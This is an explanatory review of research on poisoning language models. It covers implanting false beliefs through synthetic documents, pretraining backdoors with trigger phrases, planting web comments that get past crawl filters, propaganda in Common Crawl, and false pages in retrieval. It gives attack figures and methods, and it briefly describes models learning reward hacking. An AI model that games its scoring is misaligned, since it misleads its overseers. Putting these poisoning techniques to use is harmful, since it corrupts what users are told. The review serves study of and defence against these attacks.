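Labelling false documents as false may not stop a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that it was fake and meant to instil a false belief, and in one version they also listed the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest, even though the models identified such documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

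In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that presented fabricated claims and repeatedly warned that the claims were false. The models' average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Documents that made the same claims without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings reduced belief by only 3.8 percentage points. Belief was far lower when the models read the documents in a prompt without being trained on them.

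The way models learn to predict text may explain this. Training on the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923" makes 1923 a more probable continuation, whether or not a denial follows. Training does not require the model to connect the two sentences when a user later asks about the bridge. A denial inside the sentence should work better, because "The bridge did not open in 1923" trains the model to predict "did not". If so, a fact-checker who quotes a false claim in full and refutes it a paragraph later may help teach models that claim.

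Some forms of labeling can help, however. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true, the model stopped asserting them once the instruction was gone. It had apparently learned to play along when told to, without learning the claims as facts.

A model can go along with a false claim in its prompt, but it tends to treat the claim as something it has been told rather than something it believes. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model use a false claim in its work about as readily as fine-tuning did, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged.

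Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each preceded by a special tag that stated the document's false claim, and then used the tag to give it claims it had never seen. Their belief rate is stricter than the usual one because it counts a response only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as its source. The untrained model went along with the claim in 30% of its responses but met this stricter standard in only 8%.

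Training on 40 false claims raised the stricter rate to 0.21 with one or ten documents per claim, 0.28 with a hundred and 0.32 with five hundred. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for one document per claim, but its table lists that figure for the untrained model.) These figures measure how readily the model accepted new claims placed in the tag, and are weak evidence of how many documents it takes to teach one particular falsehood. The variety of claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the untrained model to 0.65 after training on 100 different claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

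Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into words. When the original model processed a false claim, the lens produced words like "false" and "wrong", but it mostly did not for the trained model. The trained model still abandoned false claims under pushback more often than a model fine-tuned on the particular claim. But whether a model treats text in its prompt as somebody's assertion or as its own knowledge seems to be a tendency that training can change.

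Slocum and colleagues provide the better evidence on how much text it takes for a model to believe a single falsehood. They varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims took more.

### Mixtures of true and false

The synthetic documents all contained the same false story, whereas false claims on the web usually appear alongside true ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportions of true and false statements as they continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The statements covered 52 items of general knowledge, such as whether the rubber object that hockey players hit is a puck (true) or a ball (false).

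They define belief as a preference between the two answers:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.2, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 1.1. The belief flips when this difference drops below zero, which means the model now rates "ball" as more likely than "puck".

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time, and at 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time. The rate passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false, although the abstract gives that figure for all mixtures from 50% false upwards. In every mixture, roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one. Excluding those, between a third and a half of answers were false when half the statements were false, which is not far from the half that a predictor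 copying frequencies would give.

Individual beliefs tended to stay the same over many training steps and then flip within a few, rather than drifting with the average. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. A developer who tested the model shortly before a flip could therefore see nothing wrong. Some of the old knowledge remained after the flip. When Churina and colleagues copied activations from the clean model into the late layers of a poisoned one, this restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but less often where the preference for the false answer had become strong.

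The model's beliefs about concrete, common facts changed more than its beliefs about specialised ones, though one might expect repetition in the original corpus to have protected the common facts. The percentages are shares of a corpus that contained only statements about the tested facts, so 10% false is closer to one in ten pages about a tested subject, such as hockey pucks, being wrong than to 10% of the web being false.

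### From answers to decisions

A false answer does harm mostly when somebody acts on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. The models then played a guessing game in which a fixed program showed eight city cards and asked seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. The program then picked the card that best fit the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

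That result seems to conflict with the deep beliefs that Slocum and colleagues found, probably because the documents differed. Tian and Rizoiu's false statements followed set templates and contradicted something every model has learned well, and in the earlier work, narrow, implausible material produced shallow beliefs. The game's rule can also tolerate one wrong answer out of seven.

Training on false statements did damage that the direct questions didn't reveal. Accuracy in the game fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because mixed-up answers often led the program to a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. Correcting the model didn't always repair this. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on false statements in place of the true ones and retrained them on the true capitals until they ranked the right answer higher in at least 96.4% of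 comparisons. These models then scored 10.8% in the game, slightly worse than picking at random, while models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after retraining was 82.7%. The experiment used one kind of model and three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

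Their other test used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, 1.76% of the total. They then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

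After training on the false posts, the model claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check that searched for that figure would have missed the other 8. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that correctly gave 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" still produced the arrest story in 58.3% of answers, while passages with the inflated number and accurate wording never did.

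An implanted belief can also fail to shape what a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined this using reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke well of it, but they still misbehaved broadly after learning to do it. Training had predictable effects when it added a new association, but not when it was meant to override an established one. A false date for an obscure bridge would be closer to a new association.

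### What this implies for pretraining

These results apply only partly to real attacks, because nearly all of the experiments changed a finished model, while a real attacker would more often try to get text into the first stage of training.

The largest difference is concentration. Half the fine-tuning documents used by Slocum and colleagues concerned one false claim. Those documents came to about 20 million tokens, which would be roughly 0.0003% of the 5.93 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. But the results of Churina and colleagues suggest, as the arithmetic of prediction did, that a false claim's share of the text about that particular fact matters more than its share of all the text. Twenty million tokens would far exceed everything else ever written about one small bridge.

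Timing also matters. Fine-tuning introduces the falsehood last, so no later text dilutes it, while a false page in a pretraining corpus is mixed with trillions of other tokens and followed by post-training. However, later training doesn't reliably remove a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the countries concerned, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. In the bushfire study, further training reduced the replies giving the figure 183 from 22 of 48 to 3, but the model still gave numbers that were far too high.

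Unlike pretraining from scratch, fine-tuning also has to overwrite what the model has already learned. Krestnikov's small models come closest to testing pretraining from scratch, and he also trained some of them on several competing false rules. With one false rule, his smallest models preferred the correct solution to a false one in 47% of direct comparisons. This rose to 79% with two false rules and 86% with five. The false answers together still received slightly more than half the probability, but each received less than the correct answer.

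## How false text enters training data, and how much is enough

The town hall that wants every chatbot to answer 1923 cannot fine-tune the models itself, so it has to publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them, that the developers' filters keep them, and that enough remain to outweigh the pages that give 1932. The figure of 250 documents, which some accounts give as enough, comes from an experiment on backdoors, a different kind of attack.

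### Backdoors and false beliefs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. A model with a backdoor might answer normally for months, then produce gibberish when somebody types a particular nonsense word. Testers who don't know the word will see nothing wrong. The town hall, however, wants the model to say 1923 whenever anybody asks about the bridge, in whatever words, so it has to change the model's answer in every conversation, not just those containing a trigger.

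Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried both kinds of attack. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, used 0.1% of the text for a single attack, and then post-trained the models as usual on clean examples. Three of the attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request after a trigger. The fourth had no trigger and planted short conversations in which an assistant preferred one brand to a rival or got a factual comparison wrong, for example by calling California larger than Texas.

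The gibberish backdoor survived post-training and worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The backdoor for harmful requests failed, apparently because the models could not learn to answer such requests coherently from so little text. The false beliefs also survived, and on new wordings of the planted comparisons, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

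However, 0.1% is a lot of text. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, it would be about 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply together. Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares, but only with the gibberish backdoor. They found that it could survive post-training at 0.001%, which doesn't establish that false beliefs would.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, not a fixed percentage of the corpus, so it does not get much harder as corpora grow. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. The documents taught the model to produce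 gibberish after a trigger.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the average token of the output is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

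Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where it made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples there from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another, simpler reason is probably that the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. A model that expects gibberish after it is therefore right every time, and adding more clean text would not contradict it.

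True text does contradict a false date. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 passages that give Einstein's birthday correctly. If somebody adds 250 false ones, they make up only 0.25% of the total. If the corpus and its true passages both double, the attacker needs twice as many false ones to keep the same share. The obscure bridge is much closer to the trigger case. If there are only five other pages about it in the training data, 250 false pages would make up 98% of the total. Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims, so even then 250 might be too few for the model to learn the date.

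The closest evidence on single false claims comes from fine-tuning, where Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a model believe a claim. For the more plausible claims, they could use far fewer distinct documents if they repeated them enough to keep the total amount of training the same. For one highly implausible claim, training on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

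The 250-document result does not show how many documents it takes to give a model a false belief. The models in the experiment wrote normally unless the trigger was present, and they had not been turned into assistants. The largest had 13 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of today's largest open model. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), therefore misreads the result when it describes 250 documents as enough to "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models.

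Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But 0.1% of those models' pretraining data was poisoned, hundreds of times the share Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model.

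### Getting past the crawler and the filters

All of these researchers put the false text into the corpus themselves. An attacker has to get it there through the public web.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that it was practical for outsiders to tamper with training data. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, and when a listed site's registration lapsed, a stranger could buy the site and change what later users of the dataset downloaded. They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. A snapshot can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers soon remove it from the live article. Carlini and colleagues estimated, conservatively, that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that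 corpus. In Olmo 3's final mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the tokens, and the same calculation gives less than 0.003%, which is still about 150 million tokens.

Most of a modern training corpus comes from ordinary websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on someone else's page would end up in training data. They replaced existing comments with planted ones of about 37 words on saved pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

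Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that converts a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that carried them: 28.8% passed the general rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed the test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Multiplying the three stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

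or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes.

But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which is about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's from August 2026. Many of those comments would also be blocked. In a separate count of comment software, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. If those pages pass the filters at the same rate as the others, the estimate falls to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. They also acknowledge that some sites block automated posting in ways that can't be detected from saved pages, and that other developers' crawlers and filters may behave differently. The comparison with Wikipedia is best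 read as a measure of how much of the web is exposed.

A smaller campaign looks more feasible. An attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, and Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. They take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A planted comment adds only a few dozen words to somebody else's article, and it is not known whether 250 such pages would install even a backdoor.

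The filters did little to single out the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not much higher than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter. The filters evaluate a whole page at once, so they mostly discard comments along with pages that would have failed anyway. For the same reason, it barely helped when Graf and colleagues had a language model reword comments over several rounds to get past the filters.

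Paid advertisements turned out not to be a workable way for an attacker to plant text in training data. Scripts usually load an advert after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts sat in separate frames, so their text was not part of the page.

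Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, only 1.2% of the gibberish survived, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one brand was better than another. Rewriting would therefore remove most poison of the sort that Souly and colleagues used but leave most false claims in place.

### What the planted text does to a model

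Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model, trained without the planted text, does so roughly half the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

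| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's corpus was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's corpus was about 284,000. The effects were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although one share was ten times the other. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern, but no trigger was used here. The pattern may hold because little web text addresses whether Citroën beats Renault, so little contradicts the planted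 text. It would be harder to teach a model a false date when thousands of pages give the correct one.

Post-training on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues included the most natural-looking comments, which had no question-and-answer labels, because they would be the hardest for a filter to catch. Before post-training, these comments moved the largest model's preference by about 17 to 18 points. Afterwards, its preference was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

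Post-training may not remove false beliefs from the much larger models that companies sell. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters after a longer course of post-training. Their planted text was written as chatbot conversations, which may have helped it carry over to an assistant. Both experiments compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so neither measured the share of users who would read the false one.

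Medical misinformation is a harder case because the corpus contains plenty of correct text on the subject. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open training dataset, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used 2,000 false articles, which were easy to produce because a language model wrote them. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the central finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with this vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

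The team also calculated that attacking a larger model, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, TechSpot reports. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attack depends on the share of false text rather than the number of articles. Souly and colleagues' result, published nine months later, would suggest that 2,000 articles might be enough for both models. For vaccines, the share is probably the better guide, since a larger corpus also contains more accurate text about them. To settle the question, someone would have to plant the same false medical claims in corpora of several sizes.

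### Propaganda in Common Crawl

DFRLab looked for propaganda that governments or their allies had already published. It started with the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume. Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the pages easy to collect. The directory has grown much faster than the number of archived copies.

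Forty thousand pages would be about 0.002% of one monthly crawl. If Olmo 3's filters kept them at the average rate, about one document in 26, some 1,500 would remain, spread over many different stories. A developer who blocks the site by its address could end up with none, and one with looser filters could end up with more. DFRLab expects the material to skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less text online, where the same number of pages makes up a larger share. It could not test this because the model it used, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained on text that ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

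DFRLab was able to test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. One of the articles, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word.

Other campaigns left little or no trace. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, yet DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. Common Crawl had saved only empty pages for the articles of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names, because scripts load the articles' text, as they do with advertisements. But the Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases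 as plain text, and the model reproduced one nearly verbatim, in which the Chinese state channel CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

The recall is good evidence that Llama's training data included the RT article, or copies of it from other sites. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would tell a user. Given the first sentence of an RT article, a model that predicts text well will continue in RT's style, even if it would answer a direct question about the laboratories differently. DFRLab chose a base model because post-training tends to hide memorised text, but the models people use have been post-trained. According to the audit, the model is about two generations old, a page in Common Crawl may never reach training because Meta filters its data, and this method cannot reconstruct a model's training data exactly.

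DFRLab also describes full retraining as the only remedy once harmful text is in the weights. That may be right if the aim is to remove every trace, but experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-training can change a model's answers considerably, at least for weak preferences in small models.

### Finding the damage

Keeping planted comments out of training data is easier than finding their effects later. Graf and colleagues propose that developers treat comments separately from the article above them, and compare successive crawls of a page to spot text that strangers have recently added. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text in advance and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant a few harmless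 backdoors in large training runs, at different rates, to learn how much text a backdoor requires and which ones survive to the end of training.

Standard tests are a poor way to detect whether a model was trained on false text. Oermann's team found that the popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. Tian and Rizoiu gave 14,042 general multiple-choice questions to a model they had trained on false capitals. It scored 4.4 percentage points lower than the original model, but a model trained in the same way on true capitals lost almost as much. The 0.3-point difference between the two was well within chance.

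Oermann's team therefore checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease, and flagged medical claims that the graph did not support. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct. Together, these figures imply that roughly one flag in five was wrong.

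This kind of check works with any model and needs no access to its weights or training data. But someone must first compile the relations correctly, so a hospital that relies on the check is trusting the graph's editors instead of the web. For an obscure fact, such as the opening date of a small town's bridge, probably only the town hall keeps such a record.

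## What a model does when the pages it retrieves are false

The town hall could ignore training data and try to get its 1923 page into a chatbot's search results. The page would then have to be one of the few that the model reads for a question.

### How a page gets in front of the model

When a user asks what year the bridge opened, the chatbot writes a search query, and a search program scores the pages in its index against it. In a company's private collection of documents, the program may compare nothing but text. One common formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the query. With typical settings, a word contributes

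rarity × 2.2f / (f + 0.3 + 0.9L)

where f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length divided by the average length, and rarity is a weight that is higher for words found on few pages. Suppose a short page, half the average length, and a history of the town, four times the average length, both use the word "bridge" twice. The short page scores 1.6 times the rarity weight and the history about 0.75 times. A page written to answer one exact question can therefore outrank a better source that gives the answer in passing.

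The formula doesn't measure whether a page is correct. If the query contains no year, changing 1932 to 1923 on a page doesn't change its score.

The other common method converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. This can match "inaugurated" with "opened", but two passages that differ only in the year will probably get almost the same embedding. Under either method, a forger can improve a page's rank by making its heading a question people are likely to ask.

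Web search engines also consider a site's reputation. According to its spam policies, Google generally assumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain. This should put new sites at a disadvantage against established ones, but it also gives people a reason to place pages on someone else's well-regarded site. Google forbids this when the aim is to benefit from that site's ranking.

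The search engine returns a list of titles and addresses, each with a snippet, a short extract from the page. The chatbot can then open the pages but often doesn't. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed since its training. When Luna used its own web search, it answered from snippets alone 53.6% of the time. The researchers also gave Luna and six open-model set-ups identical lists of ten results, and the share answered without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. They warn that a model may repeat misleading text from a snippet without opening the page.

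### When the page and the weights disagree

Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters. This section calls it memory. Memory conflicts with the text a model is given when the two support different answers. The simplest rules would be to always follow the text or always follow memory, but each fails on an easy case.

On 1 March 2026, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal, the payments company. A model trained before then would keep naming Chriss if it always relied on memory. Without search, Luna correctly answered only 23.3% of open questions about such changes. With search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the questions it didn't decline.

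When a retrieved page is false, a model that ignores it can do better than one that always follows it. In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, planted a false claim on his personal website. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article there that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking.

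A model's training can protect it from false pages only on subjects the training covered. As a compromise, a model could trust a page only when its training didn't cover the subject, but it would still have believed Germain, because no training text had mentioned his contest.

A better rule would weigh the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers, memory is right with probability m, the page is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that memory is right is

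m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

Suppose a model's memory is right 90% of the time and the pages it retrieves are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the two disagree and one of them is right, there is a 79% chance that the memory is right, so the model should keep its old answer. For a fact that changes often, such as a footballer's club, the memory might be right only 60% of the time. The chance then falls to 39%, and the model should switch to the page's answer. It is hard to estimate how reliable a page is, and a liar will try to make a false one look reliable.

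The PayPal case also shows that a page written in good faith can mislead. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Chriss was the chief executive. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website. The query included Chriss's name, which presumably favoured pages about him. Luna received 18 results, opened none, and answered that he was, linking to an old article on the company's site.

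A model can keep an outdated belief even when it is given a correct page. On 50 claims about sport, the open model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right Wikipedia page in the search results, and never when the page was in its prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, endorsed the outdated version 16 times out of 49 when it had to search, and 8 times when the page was in its prompt.

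Walters and colleagues then used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words, to follow some of these failures layer by layer. In qwen3-8b, a player's new club ranked above the old one in some layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The model had evidently processed the page's information but still answered with the old club. However, the prompts in this test also contained a line asserting the old club, so memory was not the only thing supporting the wrong answer.

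### Tests with false pages

Early experiments on false pages mostly simulated attackers. Yigit-Sert (2026) cites one of the best known, PoisonedRAG, as evidence that a few malicious documents in a collection can significantly change a model's behaviour. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) The experiment in Yigit-Sert's own paper, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, compares false pages with accurate ones on questions the model could already answer.

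She took 100 questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA test. Without retrieval, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 74 correctly, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. She then gave each model three passages per question and told it to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. The true passages came from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the false ones and was told to contradict the right answer subtly and in an encyclopaedic tone. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that became wrong once it had the passages.

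| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first row, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers after reading Wikipedia, and three false passages raised that loss to 42. On these figures alone, most of the loss seems to come from retrieval itself.

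The wrong answers differed in how assertive they sounded, though. Yigit-Sert graded each one from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher after three false passages than after three from Wikipedia. Because the scale stops at 2, the errors after Wikipedia passages averaged no more than 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged, while most of the errors after false passages were stated outright. A program picked the Wikipedia passages and nobody checked them, and many probably didn't address the question, whereas the false passages always did. In one example, a model that had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion changed its answer to 97 billion.

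The experiment used few questions and two fairly old models. Its false passages also contradicted the right answer more directly than most web pages would, because their author had that answer to work from.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined which of a model's correct answers are easiest to change. They tested four open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. Before asking again, they showed the model a text attributed to a source of low authority (such as a friend), medium authority (such as a blog) or high authority (such as an academic paper or famous news outlet). Some texts credited the wrong person with the right person's achievements, and others gave true but irrelevant facts about the wrong person.

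The researchers had also measured how well each model knew the facts surrounding the answer. To get a score, they multiplied the share of attempts in which the model got the main question right by the geometric mean of the same shares for the related questions. A model that is always right on the main question, and right 90% and 40% of the time on two related ones, scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

Accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 88%, depending on the model, for the 35% of facts with the highest scores, and to between 75% and 80% for the 35% with the lowest. Xu and colleagues varied the authority of the source for one model, and more authoritative sources reduced its accuracy more, especially on the low-scoring facts. A model that has learned the bridge's opening year as an isolated fact is therefore probably easier to mislead than one that has also learned about the ferry and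 the engineer.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. When one of the models, Qwen3, reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy on the low-scoring facts fell further, from 75% to 59%. Asking it to reconsider after answering raised the figure to 84%, but the same request had no effect on the older Qwen2.5 when the misleading text came with a named source. Larger size did not clearly help either, as the gap between well-connected and isolated facts showed no clear trend across Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

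These losses are much smaller than the 57% that Yigit-Sert found with three false passages. The questions may explain much of the difference, since Xu and colleagues kept only facts on which a model's answers never changed. Their main results also come from a single misleading text, and Yigit-Sert instructed the models to answer from the passages.

### What persuades a model

If two pages disagree about something the model has never learned, it has to choose between them on grounds other than its own knowledge. Wan and colleagues (2024) looked at how relevant a text was and how it was written. They did not look at who the text came from, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), which set out to test the effect of the source.

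The study used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, so that models could not answer from memory. It presented each pair as two plain tables to rule out differences of style, then attributed the tables to invented sources. The preference for a source is the change in the probability of its answer when the sources are named. For example, if a model gives each answer a 50% probability without named sources, and gives one answer 62% when its table is attributed to a civil registry and the other table to a social media user, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

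All 13 open models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Most ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made little difference. Source names made no difference when Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, so names seem to matter more in documents in a model's prompt.

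Repetition outweighed the source. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's, and the average preference moved by 30 points. Showing one copy from each of two users moved it by 34 points. But when a single copy carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. A second copy of the text had much more influence than a second user, the reverse of the weighting the jury theorem supports. Telling the models to disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

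Many of the models also chose an answer when they had no good basis for one. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 assigned an average probability of 0.2% to the option "Can't be answered". Some others assigned it a higher probability, including the Qwen2.5 model of the same size, at about 50%. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so they measure which answer a model favors. A chatbot writing freely might mention both versions.

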